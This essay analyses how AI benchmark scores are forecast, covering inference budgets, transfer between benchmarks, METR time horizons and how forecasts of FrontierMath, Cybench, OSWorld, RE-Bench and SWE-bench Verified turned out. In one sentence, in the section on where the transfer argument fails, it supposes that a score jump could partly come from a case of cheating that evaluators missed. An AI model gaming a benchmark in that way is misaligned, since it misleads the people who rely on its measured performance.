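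WeirdML has 19 unusual machine-learning tasks. Its designer estimates that each would take a person a few hours, which would cost hundreds of dollars, while an agent spends a few dollars at most. joelbkr thinks recent models might saturate the benchmark if their budget matched the cost of a person. In that case, WeirdML's estimated latent difficulty partly reflects the models' small budget.

The argument is plausible, particularly for tasks where an agent can measure its own progress, but the larger budgets are mostly untested on these three benchmarks. Longer runs scored higher on PostTrainBench, but that doesn't prove more time would help, because an agent may keep working when things are going well. A longer limit also wouldn't help agents that stop after three of their ten hours. They would need a scaffold that made them continue or start again. The HealthBench result shows that extra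 tokens barely change some scores.

### How much recent progress comes from inference spending

Ord concludes that most of the gains from training models to reason have come from the longer reasoning that this training makes possible. A company pays for training once but pays for inference every time someone uses the model, so it can't keep multiplying the length of the reasoning by 30. In another essay, Ord considers it plausible that the cost of achieving the best performance on METR's tasks has been growing exponentially. If he is right, a forecaster who extends the recent trend in scores is partly extending a trend in spending that will have to slow.

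Redwood Research disagrees, and argues in an essay that most recent progress probably came from better models. Suppose last year's model spent $1 on a task that would cost $100 in human wages, and this year's model spends $10 on a task that would cost $1,000. The cost is ten times higher, but it is still 1% of what a person would cost. Redwood Research would call this doing a larger job, and would use the term inference scaling only when the cost rises as a share of the human cost, because only that kind of spending moves AI systems closer to being more expensive than people. The essay illustrates the distinction with invented data and presents its conclusion about 2025 as a suspicion. It also allows for exceptions, such as the systems that reached a gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

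The comparison by McFadyen and colleagues gives some support to the second view. With the same scaffold and token limits, newer models solved more tasks than older ones on every benchmark the team compared task by task, and generally began to succeed at lower token counts, so higher token limits can't explain the improvement. But the newer models also often made better use of a large number of tokens, which is the effect Ord emphasises.

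Part of the disagreement is about how to divide credit for a gain that needs both training and longer reasoning. On the hardest MATH problems, Ord attributes 28 points to longer reasoning. Those points would disappear if the evaluator restricted the new model to short answers, but the older model presumably couldn't have gained them by writing 30 times as much. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) agrees with Ord that the gains come largely through longer outputs, but adds that the training lets models do some tasks they couldn't have done before with any amount of inference compute.

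Epoch AI also doubts the cost will remain a burden. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath. By December, GPT-5.2 could match that with about 5 million, at around a third of the cost. Epoch AI very roughly estimates that the price of a given level of performance falls five- to tenfold each year. It warns that benchmark results may exaggerate the fall, because small models trained to imitate larger ones do especially well on benchmarks. Even so, when a benchmark caps spending in dollars, falling prices have the same effect as raising the cap. If the estimate holds, $10 per task will buy next year what costs $50 to $100 now.

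## When a jump on one benchmark is evidence about others

A forecaster who sees scores jump on a new benchmark has to decide whether to raise forecasts for other benchmarks too. The best RE-Bench score, for example, rose from 0.61 to above 1 within a year, and some of the methods behind that rise would work elsewhere. The argument for raising the other forecasts runs as follows:

1. Scores on the new benchmark rose fast.
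2. General methods, such as extra inference compute or better scaffolds, caused the rise.
3. Nobody has yet fully applied those methods to a second benchmark.
4. So scores on the second benchmark may rise further than their own trend suggests.

### Where the argument can fail

The rise on the new benchmark may be smaller than it looks, for example if evaluators left out some tasks or missed a case of cheating. Ordinary progress can also raise scores quickly, without any new method, on a benchmark where small gains in capability produce large gains in score.

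A jump may also have a narrower cause than a general method, such as training on similar tasks or a scaffold that doesn't help on other benchmarks. Or the model may be better overall, as the newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet was on RE-Bench. A better model should also raise scores on the second benchmark, but a forecast based on that benchmark's trend already accounts for continued model improvement. The jump justifies a higher forecast only if the model improved more than usual, and then the reason is faster general progress rather than a general method.

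A jump on one benchmark may not carry over to a second if evaluators have already used the same methods there or if its rules forbid them. The AI Digest survey's one-attempt rule, for example, ruled out best-of-128 on SWE-bench Verified. WeirdML is a better candidate for a similar jump because agents have spent little on its tasks.

Even if all three premises are true, the second benchmark may be too close to its ceiling for a large gain, or its trend may already include the gain. Pimpale and colleagues fitted their strong-elicitation forecasts partly to leaderboard scores, which had risen as both models and scaffolds improved. A forecaster who extends such a trend and then adds a gain for better elicitation is probably counting part of that gain twice.

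### What correlations between benchmarks can show

The usual evidence for transfer is that models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. Researchers often measure this with principal component analysis, in which the first component is the weighted sum of benchmark scores that accounts for the most variation between models. Pimpale and colleagues cite a 2024 analysis by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto in which this component explained about 80% of the variance.

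The figure has held up on newer models. In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) analysed data from a July 2026 leaderboard, covering 12 benchmarks and 96 configurations (a configuration is a model at a particular reasoning setting). The first component explained 79.4% of the variance. Every pair of benchmarks was positively correlated, with an average rank correlation of 0.79. Zhu also predicted scores on four benchmarks that imitate professional work or multi-step tool use. A simple average of each model's scores on the other eleven benchmarks explained 77% of the variation.

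Whether two benchmarks cover the same subject seems to make only a modest difference to how closely their results correlate. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories.

Some of this agreement arises because models improve over time. Later models are generally better than early ones, so any two benchmarks will rank a 2025 model above a 2019 model. When Zhu removed the effect of release date, the main factor's share of the variation that benchmarks have in common fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. The size of that fall is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from a 5-point rise to a 33-point fall. The share also rose to 90.2% when Zhu kept only one configuration per model, even though this reduced the sample only from 96 to 89, so these percentages are not very stable.

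A test by Pimpale and colleagues gives better evidence that results on other benchmarks help predict a model's score in a way that its release date doesn't. They predicted newer models' scores on six benchmarks, using either the release date or the first principal component of the model's scores on the other benchmarks. The typical error was 14.6 percentage points with the release date and 6.8 with the other benchmarks. So when a new model does unusually well on several benchmarks, a forecaster has good reason to expect a high score on the next one.

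These correlations aren't enough to support the transfer argument, because they compare different models, and the argument is about applying a new method to a benchmark where people haven't used it. Every model on the leaderboard in Zhu's study runs in the same scaffold, so the results can't show whether a scaffold that helps on one benchmark would help on another.

Correlations between benchmarks may also weaken when a new method arrives. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, repeated the analysis for models from different periods, using four older benchmarks of general knowledge, mathematics and programming. The first component explained 92% of the variance among models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% among those released from September 2024 onward, when reasoning models appeared. Krakauer suggests that long reasoning helped more on problems that need a deep search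 for a solution than on those that need broad recall. The last period has only four models, and some benchmarks were close to saturation by then, so the fall could be mostly noise. But a fall would also be expected if a new method raised some scores much more than others, and a forecaster who relied on the older correlations would not have predicted it.

### One ability or many separate investments

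Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two worlds that would produce much the same correlations between benchmark scores. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated. Improving that ability improves performance on all of them, so a jump on one benchmark is strong evidence about the others. In the "contingent" world, each ability takes separate work, and models improve at many of them together because customers want them all and developers pay for them all. A jump on one benchmark then mostly shows which abilities a developer has been spending money on.

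Epoch AI found a little evidence for the contingent world. In its data, which include video and computer-use benchmarks, the first component explained only about half of the variance. A second, borderline significant component separated models good at agentic work from models good at vision and very hard mathematics. The five models at the agentic end were all Anthropic's Claude models, and the five at the other end were all from OpenAI. Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, and this did not also make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics.

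This question matters more for training than for the other methods. An evaluator can give a model more attempts on any benchmark that permits them, regardless of what the developer has invested in, though how much the extra attempts help may vary.

Time horizons in different domains are consistent both with AI progress being general and with it being specific to each domain. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimated them from public scores on nine benchmarks. In software, mathematics contests and science questions, the best models had time horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes, doubling every two to six months. Time horizons for using a computer through its visual interface were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at a similar rate. At one doubling every four months, a domain that is 50 times behind would take almost two years to reach the others' current level. The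 time horizon of Tesla's self-driving system doubled only about every 20 months.

So progress in one domain was a fair guide to how fast most of the others improved, but a very poor guide to their level of performance. METR warns that the estimates are noisy, and that people may build benchmarks mainly in domains where they expect progress soon. The computer-use results also show how a separate obstacle can block transfer. The paper on OSWorld, the main benchmark in that domain, attributes 75% of the failures it examined to inaccurate mouse clicks, which longer reasoning would not have fixed.

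### Tasks that a system can check for itself

Repeated attempts and long runs both help more when a system can check its own work. In early 2026 Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, concluded that this matters far more than he had thought. In *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, he considered software tasks that are easy and cheap to check and need few new ideas. He estimated that the 50% time horizon on these tasks was around 20 times the one on METR's task suite, and thought that well over 100 times was plausible. He had previously expected about 4 times. If the ratio is 20, a model with an eight-hour time horizon on METR's suite would have a 160-hour horizon on these tasks, which is about a month of full-time work for a person.

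Greenblatt's explanation is that easy checking helps both in training and at run time. In training, the developer can reward success automatically and repeatedly. At run time, the AI can write tests and revise its work until it passes them, so a bad early decision rarely ruins the result. He thinks the run-time benefit is larger. He says performance drops a lot from tasks the AI can check itself to tasks only its developer can check, and much less from there to tasks that are hard for anyone to check.

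He also ran much the same setup on several kinds of task, which is closer to a direct test of transfer than any correlation between models. On two software projects that would take people 3 to 30 years, the AI did what looked like 3 to 12 months of work. On a machine-learning task to improve something already well optimised, it made between a few days' and a little over a week's progress. It spent most of its time there on small adjustments and was poor at finding good ideas or deciding which to pursue. The AI could easily measure its results on both kinds of task, so that alone was not enough for it to do well.

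These are one person's judgements about a handful of tasks, and Greenblatt doesn't identify the two software projects. The other half of the ratio is also uncertain. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says that its suite can't reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. The figure of 20 is an informed guess and could easily be wrong by a factor of two or more.

Epoch AI and METR have since published *MirrorCode*, a benchmark of just this kind of task. A model must rebuild an existing program without seeing its source code and match its output exactly. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt a bioinformatics program of about 16,000 lines in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI believes the job would take an engineer 2 to 17 weeks. The best versions passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests. The models had probably seen some of the original programs in training, but they also rebuilt several with no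 sign of memorisation.

MirrorCode allows far larger budgets than most software benchmarks. Epoch AI says those often stop at $1 to $10 per task, while a single run of one of MirrorCode's largest tasks cost $2,600. Greenblatt doubts that better scaffolds and more spending would produce similar results on METR's suite. He thinks better scaffolds might help moderately, but that most of the 20-fold gap comes from the kinds of task in the suite. If he is right, someone who raised a forecast for METR's suite in line with the results on easily checked tasks would overshoot badly.

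### Training that favours similar tasks

In a note on the limits of time horizons, METR (2026) points out that any task a computer can grade can also be used to train models. Developers now train models extensively on such tasks, so a jump on an automatically scored benchmark may reflect practice on similar problems. RE-Bench and METR's broader suite both consist of automatically scored technical work on a computer, but this training can make scores diverge even between them if the guess about o3's training in *Why does METR score o3 as effective for such a long time* is right.

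In an experiment with small open models, *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) found that gains can transfer better from open-ended tasks to mathematics than the other way round. It compared two ways of rewarding a model during reinforcement learning. A verifier checks each answer for correctness, while a reward model estimates how good people would think it is. Training on ordinary chat requests with a reward model raised mathematics scores almost as much as training on mathematics with a verifier. But when models were trained with a verifier, their performance on open-ended tasks soon levelled off, whatever the training problems were. The largest model had 8 billion parameters, so the result may not apply to leading systems, but it is a reason to be careful about treating a jump in mathematics or coding scores as a sign of better writing or advice.

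Greenblatt similarly finds that AI systems often show poor judgement when the right choice isn't obvious, and that improvement in one domain carries over only weakly to others. He also thinks that time horizons on tasks picked at random from inside AI companies are two or three times shorter than on METR's suite. METR has found that agents do substantially worse when people assess their work as a whole than when a program scores it.

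### A worked update

Bayes' rule shows how much one jump should change a forecast. Suppose a forecaster gives a 30% probability to the claim that the methods behind a possible jump would transfer to a second benchmark. The forecaster also thinks that a fast rise on the new benchmark has an 80% chance if the methods are general enough to transfer, and a 40% chance if they aren't. Then the rise happens. The new probability of transfer is

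(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.4) = 0.24 / 0.52, or about 46%

Suppose the second benchmark has a 50% chance of a score above 80% by the forecast date if the methods transfer, and a 10% chance if they don't. Before the jump, the probability of such a score was 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.1, or 22%. The jump raises it to 0.46 × 0.5 + 0.54 × 0.1, or about 28%. The table adds other scores, also with invented probabilities.

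| Score on the second benchmark | If the methods transfer | If they don't | Forecast before the jump | Forecast after the jump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 60% | 95% | 65% | 74% | 79% |
| Above 70% | 80% | 30% | 45% | 53% |
| Above 80% | 50% | 10% | 22% | 28% |
| Above 90% | 20% | 2% | 7% | 10% |

The median forecast rises only from about 68% to 71%. A forecaster who took the jump as proof of transfer would raise it to 80%. The probability of a score above 90% rises by about two-fifths of its earlier value, while the probability of a score above 60% rises by less than a tenth. One jump should therefore mainly raise the probability of very high scores and leave the median close to where it was.

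The result depends heavily on how likely the jump was without transfer. On a steep benchmark that was about to rise anyway, that probability might be 70% instead of 40%. The jump then raises the probability of transfer only to 33%, and the probability of a score above 80% only to 23%. If a fast rise would have been very unlikely without general methods, say 10%, these probabilities become 77% and 41%. After a jump, when everybody is discussing the general explanation, it is easy to underestimate how likely the jump was without transfer.

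A similar jump on another new benchmark would raise the probability of transfer from 46% to 63%, but only if it were independent evidence. Two jumps by the same model, with the same scaffold and perhaps the same training, provide little more evidence than one. A small trial on the benchmark being forecast would usually be more informative. If a tenfold increase in budget barely changes a model's score on 50 of that benchmark's tasks, the forecaster can largely ignore the effect of the same increase on other benchmarks.

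The starting probability of 30% should also vary with the second benchmark. These features would justify a higher or lower one:

| Feature of the second benchmark | Favours transfer | Hinders transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Checking during a run | The system can test its own work | Only a hidden scorer or a person can check it |
| Rules | Many attempts or a large budget | One attempt or a tight budget |
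| Earlier elicitation | Mostly basic setups | Teams have competed for a year or more |
| Kind of work | Small improvements add up | Success needs a new idea or good judgement |
| Main obstacle | The same as on the first benchmark | A separate weakness, such as inaccurate mouse clicks |
| Current top score | Well below the ceiling | Close to the ceiling |

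## How forecasts made in late 2024 and early 2026 turned out

OpenAI announced o3 about three weeks after the AI Digest survey opened, so the survey shows how forecasters reacted to a jump on a new benchmark. According to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, 138 respondents on the survey's leaderboard answered before the announcement and 275 after it.

### The AI Digest survey

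AI Digest recruited most of the survey's 421 respondents through its newsletter and posts on X, so they were not a cross-section of AI researchers. Epoch AI reports that 73% had some professional or academic experience in AI, usually five years or less, and that half expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. Such a group might tend to forecast too high.

| Benchmark | Best score at the time | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result | Share of 80% ranges containing the result |
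|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.60, later 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55%, or 71.7% after o3 | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath | 2%, or 24% after o3 | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |

Most of the median forecasts were close. Those for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exactly right, and the one for SWE-bench Verified was seven points too high. The OSWorld and Cybench forecasts were 13 and 20 points too low. In the 2021 contest, the MATH forecast was 38 points too low after only nine months.

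More than a third of the respondents also gave ranges that they were 80% confident would contain the result. Across the five benchmarks, 81% of those ranges did, so on average their confidence was about right. This is limited evidence, because there were only five results and one surprising score makes dozens of ranges wrong at once. They did much worse on a question about company revenue. The combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI reached $30.4 billion, almost double the median forecast of $16 billion, and only 58% of the ranges included the actual figure.

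### FrontierMath before and after o3

Binksmith and colleagues told survey respondents that the first record on FrontierMath was 2% and that three winners of the Fields Medal, one of the top prizes in mathematics, had found the problems exceptionally challenging. But they also included a hint that scores might soon rise. Although OpenAI's o1-preview had scored only 1%, they expected it to do significantly better with more attempts, because it had solved a few problems more reliably than other models in a small repeated test.

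Respondents who answered before o3 was announced mostly expected slow progress. Epoch AI says their median was around 30% below the eventual result. It presumably means percentage points, since o3's score of 24% passed that median before the end of December 2024. That would put the median near 10%. The median of those who answered after the announcement was about 10 points too high, or roughly 50%.

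The overall median of 40% was therefore accurate partly by luck. It combined a group whose forecasts were far too low with a group about twice as large whose forecasts were somewhat too high. FrontierMath would probably have been the survey's worst miss if OpenAI had announced o3 a month later, and the median would probably have been too high if the announcement had come before the survey opened.

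People who saw the jump still forecast much better than people who didn't. The later group's median was around 40 points higher than the earlier group's, and a 30-point difference would have been right. Epoch AI considers this a slight overreaction, and part of it may come from a change of evaluator. The 24% score came from OpenAI's own test, and Binksmith and colleagues marked it as unconfirmed because they had to guess what o3 had cost to run. o3 scored at most 18.7% on Epoch AI's tests, which were used to resolve the forecasting question. Someone who expected a further gain of 26 points would have forecast 50% from OpenAI's figure and about 45% from Epoch AI's.

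The faulty problems in FrontierMath also lowered the score. In May 2025, Epoch AI's analyst wrote that scores would clearly exceed 50% by the end of the year, and later thought that even 75% would have been a reasonable forecast. About a quarter of the problems were at undergraduate level and half at graduate level, so a model that solved both groups would score around 75%. In early 2026, before Epoch AI published the corrections that put the benchmark's practical ceiling at about 57%, the analyst blamed the miss on overreacting to o3 and trusting those difficulty levels too much. The 40.7% score is 71% of that ceiling, so a forecast of 75% may have been nearly right for the sound problems.

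RE-Bench forecasts also rose after the announcement, although nobody had yet published a RE-Bench score for o3. Respondents apparently treated gains in mathematics and coding as evidence about how well AI could do machine-learning research.

### The misses on Cybench, OSWorld and SWE-bench Verified

Cybench has 40 tasks from professional "capture the flag" competitions, in which teams look for weaknesses in computer programs. Depending on the task, the fastest human team took between two minutes and 25 hours. The survey gave the record as 35%, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, because its organisers didn't know that the US government's AI Safety Institute had measured 45% with o1. Respondents expected a rise of 27 points, to 62%. The same rise from 45% would have given 72%, so the wrong starting point could account for about half of the 20-point miss.

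Epoch AI found that many of the few dozen respondents who explained their Cybench forecasts stressed how hard the tasks were without extending any trend in scores. Many also thought companies would avoid publishing high scores, since a model that is good at finding security weaknesses might attract scrutiny. Anthropic did publish a high score for Claude Opus 4.5, and that record was used to resolve the forecasting question.

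Scores on OpenAI's internal set of professional capture-the-flag tasks were an early sign that the forecast was too low. The o1 model scored 23%, o3 scored 58%, and Deep Research had reached 70% by May 2025. Survey respondents couldn't revise their answers, but anyone updating a forecast could have raised it then.

On OSWorld, which tests simple tasks on a computer, respondents disagreed about what limited the models. People with high forecasts saw engineering problems that more work would solve, while people with low forecasts thought language models would struggle to interpret what was on the screen. Epoch AI points out that a model can do much of OSWorld without using the visual interface, which few people knew at the time. A specific weakness can block progress on a benchmark, as inaccurate mouse clicks did for earlier models, but it stops mattering if models can work around it.

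The SWE-bench Verified forecast was too high even though some respondents started from the older record of 55%. They expected companies to optimise their models for such a prominent test, and Epoch AI thinks they were right. It isn't sure why scores didn't get closer to 90%. But the many models it had run on the benchmark had together solved 87% of the tasks. To reach the median forecast of 88%, one system with a single attempt per task had to solve slightly more than all of those models combined.

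A generally more optimistic group would have done better on some benchmarks and worse on others. On Metaculus, groups of eight to twelve people forecast higher scores than the survey did on three of the same questions. Their forecasts of 70.3% for Cybench and 70.8% for OSWorld were closer to the results than the survey's, but their 89.3% for SWE-bench Verified was further away. Staff of the AI Futures Project who took part in the survey did especially well on Cybench, where scores rose faster than most people expected. They did worst on SWE-bench Verified and RE-Bench, where their forecasts were too high.

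### Where forecasts and results differ in kind

For four of the benchmarks, the score that settled the question was not quite the quantity that respondents had been forecasting.

| Benchmark | When people forecast | When the question resolved |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Seven tasks | Five tasks |
| Cybench | 40 tasks | 39 tasks |
| OSWorld | The late-2024 tasks | Most tasks changed in July 2025 |
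| FrontierMath | After o3, a record from OpenAI's tests | A score from Epoch AI's tests |

The missing Cybench task hardly affects the result. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 32 of the other 39 tasks, and including the last one would have made its score 80% or 82.5%. The missing RE-Bench tasks could matter more, because the benchmark's seven tasks have very different maximum scores. The RE-Bench forecast of 1.1 was good, but coming within 0.03 of the 1.13 score is weak evidence that it was that precise.

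The OSWorld forecast is the hardest to judge. Besides the July update, the benchmark's maintainers changed the instructions for another 10% of the tasks, and about 10% depend on live websites. Epoch AI also raised the result from 66.3% to 72.6% after publishing its analysis, a revision that doubled the miss. Nobody knows what the best system of December 2025 would have scored on the tasks as they stood a year earlier.

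### A statistical forecast of three of the same benchmarks

In February 2025 Pimpale and colleagues forecast SWE-bench Verified, Cybench and RE-Bench by fitting curves to past results. Their method uses Elo ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models and choose the better one. As in chess, a model gains rating points when it wins, and gains more for beating a highly rated opponent. The forecast has two steps:

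Elo rating = c × release date + d

score = σ(e × Elo rating + f)

Here σ is the same S-shaped function as in the formula for latent difficulty, and c, d, e and f are numbers the researchers estimated from data. They fitted the first equation only to models that set a new record when they came out, because the aim was to predict records. They fitted the second to all their models, assuming that weaker models show the same relationship between rating and score. For the January 2026 forecast, the first equation, a straight line, gives the expected rating on that date, and the second, an S-curve, converts that rating to a score.

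Pimpale and colleagues tested this and five other methods on older data from 38 models and six benchmarks. They divided the models into four groups by release date, fitted each method to the first group and predicted the record scores in the second. Then they fitted it to the first two groups and predicted the third, and so on.

| Starting point | Straight to the score | Through Elo ratings | Through scores on other benchmarks |
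|---|---|---|---|
| Release date | 12.5 points | 9.5 points | 8.2 points |
| Computation used in training | 11.9 points | 19.7 points | 10.5 points |

The table gives the typical error of each method. Forecasting from release dates, with other benchmarks as an intermediate step, worked best, but the researchers used Elo ratings because nearly every leading model had one. The tests provide little evidence about forecasts a year ahead, since some covered periods as short as two months. They also used benchmarks that consist mostly of questions, whereas the three forecasts were for benchmarks that test models as agents.

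| Benchmark | Forecast for January 2026, weak elicitation | Strong elicitation | AI Digest median | Result, end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | No forecast | 1.1 | 1.13 |

On the first two benchmarks, the forecasts from the curves were almost the same as those from the survey respondents, and so were the errors. The six-point error on SWE-bench Verified is well within the range the earlier tests suggested, and the 16-point error on Cybench is larger than usual but not extraordinary.

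Differences in elicitation may explain why one forecast was too high and the other too low. Teams had competed on SWE-bench Verified for months, so its leaderboard scores already reflected a lot of work on scaffolds. Pimpale and colleagues noted that Cybench had received much less of this work when they found that its weak and strong forecasts were only 11 points apart. The Cybench data therefore couldn't show how much a serious effort would raise scores.

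The RE-Bench forecast had the largest error. The researchers predicted a score of 0.73 and the result was 1.13, which are 44% and 68% of the maximum they assumed, 1.67. They had scores for only eight models, all from METR, which had told them it made little effort to get the best performance out of the models. The forecast was for models with a basic setup, but Google's 1.13 came mostly from taking the best of many attempts, so the 0.40 gap overstates how badly the method predicted progress in the models themselves.

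Pimpale and colleagues' warning about inference compute fits two of the three results. Their wide uncertainty about RE-Bench was also appropriate. They expected a score of 1 around December 2026, with a 95% interval from August 2025 to May 2033. Gemini 3 Pro passed 1 in November 2025, within that interval.

Survey respondents did better than the fitted curve on RE-Bench, perhaps because they could consider factors that a fitted trend leaves out. Those who forecast 1.2 or more tended to say that the tasks gave fast feedback, suited reasoning models and would attract a lot of optimisation. Some respondents reasoned less carefully and forecast scores above the estimated maximum of 1.82. In May 2025 a small prediction market, Manifold's *What will be the best normalized score achieved*, also implied a median of about 1.1, with a 12% probability of a score of 1.6 or more.

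### AI 2027

*AI 2027*, a scenario published by the AI Futures Project in April 2025, describes how AI might develop through 2027. It forecast that the record score on SWE-bench Verified would rise 13 points, from 72% to 85%, by mid-2025. The record rose 2.5 points, and it was still below 85% at the end of the year. The forecast covered only a few months and a well-known benchmark, so unfamiliarity with the test can't explain the miss.

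When the AI Futures Project graded all of the numerical predictions for 2025 in its *AI 2027* scenario, it found that progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. Other ways of averaging give 75% or 84%. METR's 80% time horizon for coding tasks grew at 66% of the pace shown on the scenario's original graph, which contained a drawing error, but at 104% of the pace that the underlying model implied. The project also lists several benchmarks it now considers important that didn't exist when *AI 2027* was written, so the scenario has no predictions for them.

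The scenario looks less hasty a year later. In it, AI speeds up AI research by a factor of 1.9 by the end of 2026. In November 2026, METR estimated that the speed-up at Anthropic was already about twofold. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) described this as several months ahead of the scenario in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Forecasting too high a score on one benchmark doesn't show that a forecaster expects too much of AI in general.

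### Cotra's 24-hour forecast

Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher, came third in the AI Digest survey despite overestimating every benchmark except FrontierMath. Cotra had submitted that forecast a week before OpenAI announced o3. In a 14 January 2026 post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, Cotra forecast that the longest 50% time horizon METR reported by the end of the year would be 24 hours. Cotra's 20th percentile was 15 hours and the 80th was about 40.

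Claude Opus 4.5 then had the longest measured time horizon, at 4 hours and 49 minutes. Time horizons had doubled a little less than twice a year since 2019, and continuing that trend would give somewhat under 20 hours by December. Cotra raised this to 24 hours because the recent trend might have been faster.

In February METR estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released only two and a half months after Opus 4.5. On 5 March Cotra (2026), in the Planned Obsolescence post *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, called the January forecast much too conservative. METR's estimate was very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR (2026) had recently enlarged its suite to 228 tasks, but only 31 take people eight hours or more. Cotra gave more weight to the fact that Opus 4.6 had solved, at least once, 14 of the 19 software engineering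 tasks longer than eight hours. Cotra's new guess for December was over 100 hours.

RE-Bench contributed to this revision. In a technical note, METR (2026) found that Opus 4.6's time horizon drops by 40% without the publicly available tasks, mainly because the model did so well on RE-Bench. That would make it about seven hours. The January forecast was 24 hours by the end of December, and steady growth from Opus 4.5's time horizon to that level would have required about six and a half hours by February. The forecast was therefore still on course on the private tasks alone. METR thought the RE-Bench scores were legitimate, so there was no good reason to leave them out. But much of the apparent surprise came from RE-Bench's seven tasks, which are of a kind that suits AI systems unusually well.

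METR updated its measurements on 20 November 2026. That day, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities are getting harder to measure. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. A working week is about 40 hours, well above Cotra's median and close to the 80th percentile. The March guess may turn out too high, because going from 40 hours to 100 takes another 1.3 doublings, or nearly five months at that rate. A newer model would have to be well above the trend to reach 100 hours by the end of December.

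The exact number of hours depends on how one measures it. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated time horizons while allowing for uncertainty in how long people take on each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times longer or shorter. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI systems than two-minute tasks, so models crossed that range easily. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time, so that easy range can't explain the rapid growth from five hours to 40.

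Cotra's other benchmark forecast from January has done better. Cotra predicted that the top score on Epoch AI's capability index would rise from 154 to 169 by the end of 2026, continuing the trend of 15.5 points a year. Lee reports a score of 166 for GPT-6 Astra in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. The top score may be higher now, since Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that those two newer models lead the index.

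The two January forecasts don't fit together very well. Under Ho and colleagues' formula, a typical year's gain in capability multiplies the time horizon by about 7.6. Starting from 4 hours and 49 minutes, that gives 37 hours, which is much closer to what happened than the forecast of 24 hours. The formula is based on older models and is only approximate, but checking one forecast against the other would have correctly suggested that 24 hours was too low.

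Cotra also expected a score of about 80% on the three main tiers of the original FrontierMath, where the faulty problems made such a score all but impossible. Models have scored much higher on the corrected version. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 98% on the fourth and hardest tier.

In August Cotra reviewed ten predictions about tasks such as playing video games, organising events and doing mathematics, and judged that AI systems were reaching the milestones 30% to 50% faster than predicted. Progress was furthest ahead in mathematics, where several systems had earned full marks at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad. No AI system was close to organising a wedding. Cotra chose the milestones partly because they were easy to specify, which also makes them easier for AI (Planned Obsolescence, 2026).

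### Other forecasts for 2026

Experts and superforecasters expected slower growth in time horizons than Cotra did. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a survey that began on 20 April, when the longest 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year and the median superforecaster expected 3.5, which implies a doubling about every seven months. If 80% time horizons double every 3.6 months instead, as 50% time horizons have, the longest will be between seven and eight hours by the end of the year. The median expert expected it to reach eight hours in 2030.

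Another statistical forecast proved too low within a few months. *Think Fast* estimated time horizons for models that must answer without writing out their reasoning. Using data up to April 2026, it predicted that these could exceed 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* estimates that this model's time horizon is probably 15 to 40 minutes. The estimate is rough because the model has nearly saturated the tasks, but even the lower limit of 8 minutes is above the forecast for 2028.

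AI Digest's second survey closed on 25 January 2026 and covers scores at the end of December 2026, so it has no results yet. One question asks for the doubling time of METR's time horizons instead of a number of hours, which should make the answer less sensitive to errors in the human times. In March, a matching Manifold market, *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?*, implied a median of about 3.9 months. The latest reported figure is close, at 3.6 months, but AI Digest will calculate the doubling time by its own method and may use a new version of METR's suite under its rules if the tasks are similarly difficult.

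## How to write a forecast that allows for new and revised benchmarks

AI Digest needed a rule about new versions of METR's suite because benchmarks often change between the day someone writes a forecast and the day it resolves. A forecaster can decide in advance what will count and use methods that don't depend on a few early scores.

### Benchmarks that change before the date

OSWorld changed while forecasts about it were still open. On 28 July 2025, its maintainers released OSWorld-Verified as an in-place upgrade. XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) describes how about ten people spent two months fixing more than 300 problems. Some tasks had broken because websites had changed or started to block automated visitors. Others had vague instructions, or scorers that rejected valid solutions. The team mostly changed the scorers rather than the tasks, so that old and new scores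 would stay comparable.

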